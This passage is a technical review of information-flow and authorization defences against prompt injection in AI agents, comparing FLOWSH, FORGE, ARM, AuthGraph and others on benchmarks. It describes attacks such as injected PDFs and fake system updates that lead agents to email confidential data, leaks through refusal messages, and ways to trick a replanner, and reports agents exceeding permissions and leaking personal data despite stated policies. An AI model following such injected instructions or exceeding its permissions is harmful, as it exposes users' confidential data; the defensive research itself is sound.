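Kim and colleagues used 89 shell tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark and wrote 17 tasks based on office and software work, such as planning a week from chat messages and a calendar. They also created 19 attacks on the office tasks, 11 designed to overwrite a protected file that would run code later and 8 designed to send out confidential data. As soon as the attack text reached the model, the researchers gave the attacker complete control of the model's output, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists injection. They ran everything three times with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol.

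The comparison included three sandboxes. The lax one allows everything, the standard one limits file changes and websites to common choices, and the strict one blocks all file changes and nearly all websites. A fourth alternative tracks labels for the agent but treats all shell output as untrusted and confidential. All four alternatives except the strict sandbox require approval before every shell command.

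In the first set of tests, an ideal approver rejected every call that an attack had influenced and accepted the rest:

| Defence | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed office task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed Terminal-Bench task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
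| Agent labels only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Compared with the lax sandbox, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals on the office tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. Its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower on the office tasks and 9.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench. The reduction in approvals was larger on Terminal-Bench partly because the researchers labeled its task files as trusted and public, which left less for the rules to protect.

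No attack succeeded against any defence in these tests, even the lax sandbox, because the approver never made a mistake. The tests without an approver are more informative. In those, the lax and standard sandboxes ran whatever their limits allowed, and FLOWSH blocked anything that broke a rule.

| Defence | Office tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
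| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Agent labels only | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| FLOWSH | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

Of the three defences that stopped every attack, FLOWSH completed the most tasks. Its failures were concentrated in office tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data, like Dana's work with the supplier's PDF and the payroll file. Without an approver, it completed only 6 of the 27 runs of this kind, but all 24 runs that involved only trusted data or only public data. With the ideal approver, it completed 21 of the 27, averaging about 2.5 approvals each.

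Real approvers are not ideal, but in 39 of 45 attack runs with an approver, FLOWSH's first request concerned the attack itself, so earlier requests would not have bored the user. The request also lists the affected files or servers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether this information helps people make better decisions.

FLOWSH also makes agents slower. A shell call took between 0.4 and 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the lax sandbox, and whole tasks took 17–34% longer. It can't run programs that need to keep running after a command ends, such as web servers. This limitation accounted for 21 of its 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs with the ideal approver.

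### Who assigns the first label

Joins determine the label of a summary, but someone or something has to label the original files. Costa and colleagues assume that the labels already exist or that the system can infer them. In their tests, for example, an email's readers were its sender and recipients. Microsoft also suggests using the list of who can read a file as its label, so Dana's company could take the payroll file's readers from its permission graph. An access list doesn't help with integrity, because it doesn't show who wrote a PDF.

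FLOWSH takes its initial labels from a configuration file. In the tests, it treated a file with no stored label as untrusted and readable only by the user, which is a safe default. But the researchers labeled particular folders for each task, often as trusted. If Dana's company labeled a project folder as trusted, a supplier's PDF that someone had already saved there would become trusted.

The tests also treated package repositories as trusted, although attackers sometimes publish malicious packages. If Dana's agent installed such a package without having read anything untrusted, the package's code could run with a trusted label. Under the "either" option, which FLOWSH used for network requests, that code could send the payroll file to any server. Requiring the confidentiality rule every time would block this but would also produce more approval requests.

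*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and Trampert, 2026) applies information-flow control to browser agents, using labels on individual parts of a web page. The labels could separate a shop's own prices from its customers' reviews. No attacks succeeded in the paper's tests, but the researchers built the 28 test websites themselves and included correct labels. On the open web, somebody would have to add labels to every site, and the agent would need a reason to trust them.

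Labels can also become outdated. If Omar left the payroll group, removing him as a reader on the payroll file's label wouldn't automatically remove him from the labels on summaries that FLOWSH had already saved.

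## FORGE: one rule over identity, data class and history

A label in FIDES or FLOWSH records only whether an outsider could have influenced an item and who may read it. It doesn't show which agent handled the data, whether a manager approved a step, or the order of events. FORGE, built by Palumbo and colleagues, keeps the whole execution graph, and its rules can query the graph alongside facts about identities, files and recipients. Palumbo and colleagues called the system PCAS in the first version of their paper, from February 2026, and other papers use both names.

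### Datalog and the facts it works on

FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. In a Datalog rule, the symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Two rules are enough to define when one event depends on another:

```
Depends(later, earlier) :- Edge(earlier, later).
Depends(later, earlier) :- Depends(later, between), Edge(earlier, between).
```

Under the first rule, an event depends on an earlier one if the execution graph has an edge between them. The second rule extends a chain of dependencies by one step. Because it refers to `Depends` itself, the engine can apply it repeatedly to cover chains of any length. Cedar can't do this because it has no loops. A general-purpose programming language could, but rules written in one might never finish running. Datalog rules always finish, in time that grows polynomially with the number of facts.

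These are the main facts that the rules can use:

| Fact | Meaning | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `Actions(a)` | the agent wants to make call a | the software that intercepts the call |
| `AuthenticatedEntity(e)` | the caller has proved that it is e | a certificate, login token or API key, which the policy engine verifies |
| `EntityRole(e, role)` | e has this role | the company's identity records |
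| `file_security_level(path)` | the class of a file | a function that the company supplies |
| `recipient_clearance(address)` | the highest class a recipient may see | a function that the company supplies |
| `ToolResult(id, tool, args)` | event id is the result of this tool | the execution graph |
| `Edge(src, dst)` | event src may have influenced event dst | the execution graph |

A call goes ahead only if the caller has proved its identity and, as in Cedar, at least one rule allows the call and no rule denies it.

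When a model responds, FORGE draws an edge to the response from every message and tool result in the model's input. If the response goes to another agent, the chain of edges continues there. This is as cautious as joining every label in the conversation, but the graph keeps the sources separate, so a rule can check for one particular file or approval.

### Deriving the verdict on request C

Palumbo and colleagues publish a "toxic flow" rule, which blocks email to outsiders when the agent has read both sensitive and untrusted material. Adapted to Dana's tools, it looks like this:

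```
Untrusted(e) :- ToolResult(e, "open_attachment", args).
Untrusted(e) :- Depends(e, earlier), Untrusted(earlier).

Sensitive(e) :- ToolResult(e, "read_file", args), is_confidential(args).
Sensitive(e) :- Depends(e, earlier), Sensitive(earlier).

Denied(a) :-
    Actions(a), is_tool(a, "send_email"),
    Current(e), Untrusted(e), Sensitive(e),
    recipient_is_external(tool_arg_string(a, "to")).
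```

`Current(e)` identifies the message in which the model asks for the call. In request C, let p be the contents of the payroll file, q the text of the PDF and m the model's message. The engine reaches its verdict like this:

1. Event q is the result of `open_attachment`, so `Untrusted(q)` holds.
2. The graph has an edge from q to m, so m depends on q and `Untrusted(m)` holds.
3. Event p is the contents of a confidential file, so `Sensitive(p)` holds. An edge from p to m gives `Sensitive(m)`.
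4. The address in the call is outside the company, so `recipient_is_external` is true.
5. Every condition of the last rule holds, so the engine derives `Denied(a)` and the email doesn't go out.

Request A has no event q, so the engine can't derive `Untrusted(m)`. Omar's address is also inside the company. In request B, the engine derives both `Untrusted(m)` and `Sensitive(m)`, but the recipient is still Omar, so the rule doesn't apply.

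Like the "either" option in FIDES, this rule allows any disclosure that nothing untrusted has influenced. It also treats every colleague alike, so the agent could send the summary to someone in marketing. A company could add a rule that looks up the recipient's permissions:

```
Denied(a) :-
    Actions(a), is_tool(a, "send_email"),
    Current(e), Depends(e, source),
    ToolResult(source, "read_file", args),
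    not may_read(tool_arg_string(a, "to"), args).
```

The company would have to write the `may_read` function, perhaps as a query to OpenFGA. The execution graph links the email back to the payroll file, a link the OpenFGA check lacked. The rule also handles several sources correctly, because it denies the call if even one is a file that the recipient may not read.

Another of the paper's policies relies more on identity. It is based on Bell and LaPadula's 1973 model of access to classified information. Every agent, file and recipient has a clearance level. An agent may not read a file above its own level ("no read up") or send a message to a recipient below it ("no write down").

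| Policy | A (to Omar) | B (to Omar, after the PDF) | C (to an outside address, after the PDF) | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic flow | allow | allow | deny | payroll data can go to any colleague |
| Recipient must have access to every file the agent has read | allow | allow | deny | blocks unrelated email to suppliers after the agent reads the payroll file |
| Clearance levels, with the agent cleared for payroll | allow | allow | deny | blocks all email to suppliers, even if the agent has read nothing |

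None of these policies blocks B, but a company that wanted to could drop the condition about external recipients from the toxic-flow rule.

Rules over the graph can also require a step before an action. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to block a coding agent from publishing code until a security scanner had passed every edit. The scan has to depend on the edit, so the agent can't scan first and change the code afterwards. A rule that only required a scan within the past hour would allow that.

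### The guarantee and its two conditions

Palumbo and colleagues prove that no call forbidden by the policy can run, provided that two conditions hold:

- **Complete mediation:** FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect.
- **Accurate facts:** the facts that the engine receives are correct, including the edges of the execution graph.

The proof makes no assumptions about the model, which may be mistaken or entirely under an attacker's control. The proof's practical value depends on how well a deployment meets the two conditions.

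FORGE intercepts calls by wrapping the functions that run tools in several agent frameworks. It also wraps two common Python libraries for web requests, so a tool that uses them can't bypass the check. These web checks are off by default in SASY, the software FORGE's developers released. SASY skips any framework it can't use and prints a warning, unless that framework is marked as required.

SASY's *Enforce Policy on Claude Code* describes another release, which works with Anthropic's coding agent. It checks only the agent's own tool calls and blocks them by default if the local checker stops responding. Unlike FLOWSH's sandbox, it doesn't monitor what an approved command does once it is running.

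Missing facts can cause either leaks or needless refusals. If the graph lacks the edge from the payroll file to the email, the toxic-flow rule doesn't apply and the email goes out. If it lacks a record of a manager's approval, a rule that requires approval blocks a legitimate call. FORGE delays each verdict until the engine's copy of the graph includes everything registered before the call. This avoids the problem in AgentCore, where a fast agent could act before the log was up to date. However, Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that FORGE can miss messages from tasks that a framework runs concurrently. Developers who call SASY's client directly must record the dependencies themselves.

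### Facts that come from a classifier

Some FORGE rules rely on a language model's judgment of text. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a manager's agent asks Alex's personal agent whether Alex is free this week. The first draft of the reply mentions doctor's appointments and a failed client pitch. A rule calls a language model to check whether the reply gives reasons for Alex's absences, and FORGE blocks the draft. The second draft gives only the times. If the model had missed the doctor's appointments, the rule would have let them through. Palumbo and colleagues say the error rate of such checks under attack is still an open question.

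Turning a classifier's probability into true or false can also hide risk. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give an example with two messages that might contain secrets about a company. A classifier puts the probability at 0.45 for one and 0.25 for the other. With a threshold of 0.5, both count as harmless, and the agent may send text based on them to an outside service. But the probability that *at least one* contains a secret is higher:

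```
if the two are independent:     1 − (0.55 × 0.75) ≈ 0.59
whatever the correlation:       between 0.45 and 0.70
```

Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate an upper bound that holds for any correlation and block the call if it is too high. This is safer but can block a lot of harmless work. In the worst case the probabilities add up, so twenty messages with a 3% risk each give a bound of 60%. Their method also assumes that an attacker can't cause the classifier's errors, which is a strong assumption when an attacker may have written the text.

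### Data theft and drug safety

Palumbo and colleagues test data theft with an agent that can list files, read them and send email. Each file is classified at one of four levels, from unclassified to top secret. A user asks about a company's conflicts of interest, and the file on that company contains a fake system update with instructions for the agent to email top-secret merger plans to an outside "auditor".

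The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini. With only a prompt forbidding data theft, the attack succeeded in 5 of 5 trials. With FORGE, it succeeded in 0 of 5 trials under each of three policies. One was the toxic-flow policy, and the other two used clearance levels, with the agent cleared for top secret in one and secret in the other. The model still followed the injected instructions, trying to email an outsider six times in the five toxic-flow trials. In a separate harmless task, the agent emailed a report summary to a cleared colleague in every trial, with or without FORGE.

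Five trials of a single attack on a small model are too few to estimate how often prompts fail. The zeros depend mainly on the rules and labels, because the engine has to block the email once the facts are correct.

The drug-safety test uses MALADE, a group of five agents that assess whether a type of drug is linked to a medical outcome (pharmacovigilance). One agent looks up drug labels in a database run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The policy requires this agent to get approval first, and the approval counts only in the session where the agent obtained it.

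The researchers asked agents three questions, such as whether beta blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack, and ran each question five times with FORGE and five times without it. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised accesses to the database in 15 trials. They made none when FORGE was on, as it blocked 40 attempts. After each block, the agent followed the refusal message, requested approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct both with and without FORGE.

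The drug labels are public, so this test measures whether FORGE can enforce a procedure, not whether it can protect secrets. The test also depends on the agent understanding the refusal message. That message named the blocked address and the tool to call, and included an instruction to keep calling that tool until the agent received approval.

### Customer service

τ²-bench is a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers and has to follow a company's rules. Palumbo and colleagues ran all 50 airline tasks and all 114 retail tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each model did each task four times with FORGE and four times without it, for a total of 1,968 trials per condition. The agents had the written policy in their prompts in both conditions.

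The success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from about 86% to 87% in the retail tasks. The airline gain came entirely from cases where FORGE had blocked something:

| Airline cases, each one model on one task | Number of cases | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FORGE blocked at least one call | 33 | 38.6% | 69.7% |
| FORGE blocked nothing | 117 | 84.8% | 84.8% |

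In the airline tasks, refusals most often occurred because agents tried to cancel bookings that didn't qualify for cancellation. Agents also added baggage that the customer hadn't requested. Of the 68 airline trials with a refusal, 52 still succeeded, so the refusals often worked as corrections.

The PCAS version of the paper reported a much larger improvement, from 48% to 93%. That test used only six of the benchmark's tasks, chosen to cover particular kinds of violation, so the newer figures are a better guide to ordinary customer service.

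The benchmark's scores also miss some violations. In 17 of the retail trials without FORGE, agents looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those trials still received full marks. However, FORGE enforces only the rules that someone has written in Datalog. Both companies' policies allow only one tool call at a time, but the researchers didn't write a rule for this, and about a third of the airline turns with tool calls broke the requirement, with or without FORGE.

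### Translating a written policy

Writing dozens of Datalog rules by hand takes time, so Palumbo and colleagues also had a language model translate the airline policy. They revised each translation until its decisions on recorded conversations matched those of a model acting as judge. They then tested five translations on three new tasks, running each task five times per translation. Two translations succeeded in all 15 trials, but another succeeded in only 10 because it failed one task all five times.

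The main error was a rule that required a special reason for every cancellation, when the written policy required one only for customers relying on travel insurance. The recorded conversations couldn't reveal this mistake because they contained three attempted cancellations, all of which the judge considered violations. A rule that banned every cancellation would have matched the judge's verdicts on all three. A company that tests its rules should therefore include calls that the rules ought to allow.

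### AgentDojo and the origin of each argument

For AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues wrote a more precise policy that checks where each argument in a call came from. If the agent has read untrusted content, it may send data only to a destination found in the user's request or another trusted source. It may delete something only if the user asked for a deletion, and the policy also checks the target. For example, if the user asks to delete the largest file, the engine uses the file list to identify it.

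That rule had to be corrected because, after the agent deletes the largest file, an attacker could get it to read the list again and delete the next largest. The final policy refuses the deletion if any list in the conversation points to a different file.

The tests used GPT-4o and ran the whole benchmark five times, with 4,745 attacked runs for each defence. All three defences in this table also repeat the user's request after every batch of tool results, which helps the model stay on task.

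| Defence | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating the request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| With the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| With the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The provenance policy preserved far more utility than the FIDES policy, with a similar attack success rate. However, the researchers ran the FIDES policy on AgentDojo's standard agent, without the variables that FIDES uses to keep untrusted text out of the conversation. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, the full FIDES system completed 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent with the same rules. A similar gain would close less than a third of the utility gap between the two policies. The comparison may also favor the provenance policy because its rule for finding the largest file may suit AgentDojo's tasks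 better than a typical company's.

Even so, utility was 21 percentage points lower with the provenance policy than with prompting alone. In 33 of the 43 attacks still scored as successful, FORGE had blocked every harmful call, but the benchmark counted the attempt. In the other 10, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE couldn't stop because the agent didn't need a tool to do it.

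In Dana's office, the destination rule would allow A and B, since Dana named Omar in her request. It would block C if the outside address came from the PDF. But the destination rule alone, like a list of approved addresses in AgentCore, wouldn't stop payroll data from going to a supplier the company trusts.

These are the average times per run:

| Test | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
| --- | --- | --- |
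| Data theft | 5.3 seconds | 7.6–11.1 seconds, depending on the policy |
| Drug safety | 59.4 seconds | 67.3 seconds |
| AgentDojo, provenance policy | 5.9 seconds | 7.7 seconds |

In the drug-safety test, the extra time came mainly from the agent asking for approval and retrying. The extra cost in the data theft and drug-safety tests was at most about one cent per run.

### What an agent can learn from a refusal

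A blocked call can still leak information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that follows injected instructions and tries to read `/etc/shadow`, a protected password file on Linux. The policy engine blocks the call, but if the error is "permission denied" instead of "file not found", the agent can infer that the file exists and email that fact to the attacker. The email contains nothing from any file, so a system that tracks only the data returned by tools would not detect the leak.

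Almost every Linux computer has that file, so this leak is harmless. A leak in Dana's office could be more serious. The supplier's PDF could contain an instruction for her agent to open a file called `end-supplier-contract.docx`. A refusal would confirm that the file exists, which the supplier would like to know before its next negotiation. Chinaei also describes attacks that try many filenames or pass the result through a calculator to disguise it.

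Chinaei's proposed defence, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), records every refusal as a node in its graph, draws an edge from that node to the next tool call, and blocks that call. ARM can't detect whether the refusal influenced the model, so it relies on timing instead.

This rule is crude. Chinaei acknowledges that it can block a harmless call that follows a refusal and miss an attack that takes several more steps. Worse, the published algorithm, taken literally, would let one refusal block every later call, because each blocked call becomes a new refusal that links to the next one. Chinaei's remarks about missed attacks suggest that the software doesn't behave this way. But even blocking only the next call would interfere with FORGE's approach to recovery. In the drug-safety test, the agent's next step after a refusal was to request approval, and ARM would have blocked that request.

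Chinaei tested ARM on three scripted scenarios, with no live model:

| Scenario | What ARM detects |
| --- | --- |
| The agent fails to read a protected file, then emails that it exists | the edge from the refusal to the email |
| The agent reads an untrusted email, reformats it with another tool and sends the result | the chain back to the untrusted email |
| The agent sends a message to an address from a contact record whose name is trusted but whose email address isn't | the separate label on the address |

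ARM blocked all three, while a simpler system that only checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the session blocked none. Each check took less than a millisecond. Because Chinaei designed each scenario so that one of ARM's features would decide the result, the test shows that the features work but not how often they would block legitimate calls. The simpler system also wasn't a copy of PCAS. FORGE can already follow chains like the one in the second scenario, and its provenance policy checks individual arguments, which covers the third, so only the leak through a refusal is a new problem.

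Chinaei's criticism of PCAS was correct, because PCAS added no node to its graph when it refused an action. According to SASY's *How Enforcement Works*, the current software's graph includes every policy decision, and developers can look up which calls the engine refused. But a recorded refusal has no effect unless a rule uses it, and the toxic-flow rule checks only for sensitive files that the agent has read.

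Whether this leaves a gap depends on the other rules. If toxic flow is the only restriction, the agent can read every file and is refused only when it tries to email an outsider. Any later email to an outsider would fail for the same reason. But Dana's company would also restrict which files her agent may open. After the agent read the PDF and failed to open the contract file, its conversation would contain untrusted text but no sensitive file, so the toxic-flow rule would let it email the supplier that the contract file exists.

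The company could close this gap by treating refusals as sensitive events. `Depends` would carry that status through the rest of the conversation, so waiting a few steps or using a calculator wouldn't help the attacker. This would block less than ARM's timing rule, because toxic flow applies only to email to outsiders and only when the agent has also read something untrusted. The agent could still request an approval or write to Omar. But after one mistaken attempt to open a file, Dana's agent might be unable to answer the supplier for the rest of the conversation.

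FORGE's explanations make the leak larger. When the toxic-flow rule blocks an email, the agent gets a message that the call involves both sensitive and untrusted data, which reveals something about how the company classifies its files. Removing all explanations would make it harder for agents to correct their mistakes. A reasonable compromise would be to explain missing steps, such as an approval, but return the same error for a forbidden file as for one that doesn't exist.

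## AuthGraph: comparing a call with what the user asked for

A company writes its FORGE rules before a run starts, so they cover kinds of calls, not a user's specific request. Suppose Dana asks her agent to email Omar the date of a budget meeting, and the agent adds everyone's salary. Omar is allowed to read the payroll file, the agent acts for Dana, and it has permission to use `send_email`. The actor, the data class and the tool permission are all in order, but checking only these three leaves out the purpose of the call, so it misses that Dana didn't ask the agent to send salaries.

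### Permission to read, but not to pass on

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether agents respect a purpose stated in their instructions. In each session, a model received an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, along with a request to prepare neutral background for a product offer. The model wasn't supposed to put the customer's profile in the tool call.

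The researchers combined six levels of pressure with four versions of the privacy policy and ran every combination once on each of five models, for 120 sessions. At the lowest level of pressure, the tool just had empty slots for the profile. At the highest, a supposed compliance lead ordered the agent in a memo to fill them in, even if another instruction forbade it.

| Policy in the prompt | Sessions that leaked at least one value |
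| --- | --- |
| None | 20 of 30 |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Don't send these four fields without authorisation | 14 of 30 |
| Don't send them for this purpose and destination, whatever a memo claims | 8 of 30 |

There were 40 violations in the 90 sessions with a stated restriction. Sessions that leaked exposed an average of 3.25 of the four values. Under the strictest policy, neither DeepSeek model leaked, but the three Claude models still leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, 5 of 24, but that figure is probably too low because the researchers could extract arguments from only 14 of its responses, and the other 10 counted as clean.

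A model could also use a forbidden value without copying it, for example by offering richer customers a more expensive product. To test this, Dong and colleagues changed only the income, to $75,000, $175,000 or $275,000, and compared the resulting calls. The two DeepSeek models made 60 calls under a policy that prohibited using income. Their wording varied even when the income stayed the same. The arguments differed in all 120 comparisons between repeats with the same income and in 58 of the 60 comparisons between different incomes. The product tier was "standard" in all 60 calls, so the test found no hidden influence. In a control where the policy allowed income to determine the tier, the models chose the expected tier in all 30 calls, so the test could have detected an effect.

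The same caution applies to replaying Dana's run without the PDF to see whether her email changes. It might have changed anyway.

The study used one task with invented customers, and the researchers captured the proposed calls without running them, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often real agents leak data. The results still show that a policy in the prompt is unreliable even when it covers the exact fields.

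Dong and colleagues define a violation as a value that reaches an argument without permission, where the permission depends on five things:

```
allow(source, data, purpose, destination, argument)
```

The proposed monitor takes the purpose from the current task and checks each value against the purposes recorded for it. In a test with scripted calls, it blocked all 21 prohibited calls and ran all 3 permitted ones. This shows the mechanism works, but a company would have to record the permitted purposes for every kind of data.

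### A plan and a record of the run

AuthGraph gets the purpose from the user's request instead. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, published the design in May 2026. It has three parts, all of which use language models:

- **The planner** sees only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes the authorization graph, a sequence of expected tool calls with a permitted source for each important argument.
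- **The graph builder** sees everything that happened in the run, including any injected text, and records it in a second graph.
- **The checker** compares the two before a call goes ahead.

The planner can choose from four kinds of source:

| Permitted source | Meaning | How the checker tests it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `user_prompt` | The value appears in the user's request | A model compares them |
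| `observation_direct` | The agent copied the value from a named tool's result | A text search, then a model if the search fails |
| `observation_nl` | The agent worked the value out from a named tool's result | A model judges it |
| `any` | The user left the choice to the agent | No test |

In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to read a conference invitation, book a flight and a hotel, and add the trip to the calendar. The run goes like this:

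1. The planner lists the expected tools. It also specifies that the flight code for `book_flight` must come from `search_flights`.
2. The flight search returns two codes, FL-456 and FL-789.
3. The hotel search returns a listing that an attacker has altered. It advertises a flight with the code EVIL-123 and includes an instruction to verify the offer at evil.com.
4. The agent looks at the calendar, which isn't in the plan. The checker's model accepts this as a harmless extra step.
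5. The agent tries to open evil.com. The model finds no connection to the task, so the checker blocks the call.
6. The agent calls `book_flight` with EVIL-123. The tool is correct, but the code doesn't appear in the flight results, so the checker refuses.

Once the agent has used up the steps in the plan, the checker blocks any tool outside the plan without consulting a model.

AuthGraph can distinguish between two untrusted sources. Outsiders could have written both the flight results and the hotel listing, so a rule that only separates trusted text from untrusted text would treat them alike. That rule would either allow the fake code or stop the agent from booking any flight it had found online.

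Other recent systems also treat an argument's source as evidence. *ToolFence* (2026) labels each argument as coming from the user, a named tool or the model, and a judge model treats a match with the user's request as strong support. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes PACT, which attaches sources to each value. When PACT combines two values, it merges their sources and trust levels much as FIDES joins labels. AuthGraph's text search is simpler but can match by coincidence, for example if a payment amount of "100" appears in the permitted source for an unrelated reason.

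Two details of the published design are odd. First, the checker hardly uses the second graph. It takes the list of calls from the graph but ignores the builder's account of what influenced what, because injected text could have misled the builder. To check the arguments, it searches the tools' original results instead. An ordinary log contains both the calls and the results.

Second, the published prompt for the model that checks arguments doesn't fit the travel example. When the text search fails, that model gets the results from the permitted source and must approve the value unless it can quote an injected instruction demanding it. The flight results contain no such instruction, so a model that followed the prompt literally would approve EVIL-123. The software presumably handles copied values more strictly, but anyone rebuilding AuthGraph from the paper should check this.

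### AuthGraph against CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT

AuthGraph's paper compares it with three systems that also constrain an agent based on the user's request:

- **CaMeL** writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. Wang, Li and Tian say that CaMeL doesn't track where values originate, but according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), it checks calls using the data's origin.
- **Progent**, described by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, has a model write rules about tool names and arguments for each task and update them during the run.
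- **DRIFT**, described by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, plans a sequence of calls with a checklist for their arguments. It allows unplanned calls that only read data, and a model decides whether other unplanned calls fit the user's request.

These are the results on AgentDojo:

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: attack success | GPT-4o-mini: utility | GPT-4o: attack success | GPT-4o: utility |
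| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17% | 73% | 40% | 79% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 48% | 0% | 53% |
| Progent | 2% | 64% | 2% | 76% |
| DRIFT | 3% | 52% | 2% | 70% |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 69% | 1% | 76% |

The second benchmark, *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), has 60 user tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life, and 560 test cases that include an attack. Every task requires the agent to change its plan after seeing something along the way, which only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. The tasks also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a request to log in before paying, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring all outside instructions.

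| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: attack success | GPT-4o-mini: utility | GPT-4o: attack success | GPT-4o: utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52% | 50% | 39% | 53% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 10% | 6% | 2% | 7% |
| DRIFT | 3% | 18% | 1% | 30% |
| AuthGraph | 2% | 37% | 2% | 51% |

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph performed almost the same as Progent. With attacks present, it completed 58% of the user tasks, slightly fewer than Progent (61%) or DRIFT (62%). The evidence favoring AuthGraph comes from AgentDyn, where it kept nearly all of GPT-4o's utility. CaMeL completed no tasks there because it commits to a program before the agent has seen anything. Li, Wen and colleagues found that Progent struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools, and that its mistakes built up over long tasks.

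The GPT-4o figures are probably the fairer comparison, because AuthGraph used GPT-4o for its builder and checker even when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. Wang, Li and Tian also tested two open models on AgentDojo. With Qwen-2.5-70B, attack success fell from 15% to 2% and utility fell by 6 points. With DeepSeek-r1-70B, attack success fell from 31% to 3% and utility fell by 3 points.

Removing the argument check raised attack success with GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 1% to 18%. AuthGraph raised the average time per task from 5.3 to 9.9 seconds and used about four times as many tokens, while CaMeL took 49 seconds.

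In DRIFT's paper, which tested GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, adding only the planner, which holds the agent to a fixed plan, cut attack success from 30.7% to 2.1% but also cut utility from 63.6% to 43.2%. Letting a model approve deviations from the plan raised utility to 58.5% and attack success to 5.4%. DRIFT also masks instructions that conflict with the user's request, which lowered attack success to 1.4%. AuthGraph's paper reports 17% attack success for the undefended agent on the same model and benchmark, far from DRIFT's 30.7%, so figures from the two papers shouldn't be compared directly.

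### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

Wang, Li and Tian describe the authorization graph as "information-theoretically independent of any injected content". That is true of the graph's first version if, as they assume, the attacker can't write to the request or the tool descriptions. But the plan can still be wrong. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) separates expressed intent (the user's actual request) from inferred intent (a program's interpretation of it). AuthGraph's plan is inferred intent, produced by GPT-4o-mini. If the planner omits an argument's source, the checker skips that argument.

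The independence also ends when the planner has to extend the plan. For a request such as "check my inbox and reply to urgent emails", the planner can't determine the recipients in advance, so it marks a step for replanning and lists the tools it may add later. When the agent reaches that step, the planner reads the emails and writes the rest of the plan.

Code then verifies that the new steps use only the listed tools, so an injected email can't add a bank transfer if the list contains only `send_email`. But the planner also decides where the recipient may come from, and it does so after reading the attacker's text. That text could trick it into choosing `any`, which would turn off the check on the recipient, the argument the attacker wants to change.

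Progent is stricter here. It uses a solver, a program that decides logical formulas, to check each proposed update to its rules. Progent applies an update automatically if it only narrows the rules, but an update that allows any call the old rules refused needs approval. Adding a new recipient would need approval even if the tool stayed the same. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed approval. This protection depends on the approver, and Progent can also be set to approve every update.

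AuthGraph's tests left out some attacks where the user had told the agent to rely on outside content. In one example, the user writes, "Invite Alice to my repo. Her info is in /user/info." An attacker has added an instruction to that file to invite a different address. The plan allows the address to come from the file, and the attacker's address does, so the text search accepts it.

Wang, Li and Tian argue that this isn't a violation, because the user chose to trust the file and bears the risk. That is reasonable for a request like "do whatever the email says", but much less convincing when the user asked to invite Alice. The user trusted the file to supply *Alice's* address, not to choose someone else to invite, and a defence against prompt injection exists to prevent that kind of substitution.

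The exclusion also affects the reported results. About 40% of the AgentDyn tasks involve this kind of trust. The researchers found two missed attacks among 60 samples and removed them from the reported figures. Two in 60 is about 3%, which is more than the 2% attack success rate that AuthGraph reports for the benchmark. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks generally succeed more often when the request leaves the action or its arguments to outside content.

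### The right source with the wrong value

If an attacker alters the flight search itself, EVIL-123 will appear in the results and pass the check, a limit Wang, Li and Tian acknowledge. Breaking into an airline's database is hard, but an attacker may not need to, because many tools return reliable records together with text written by outsiders. A bank's transaction list, for example, contains account numbers maintained by the bank and notes written by whoever sent the money. If the check names the whole tool as the permitted source, it accepts values from the notes as well as the bank's own records.

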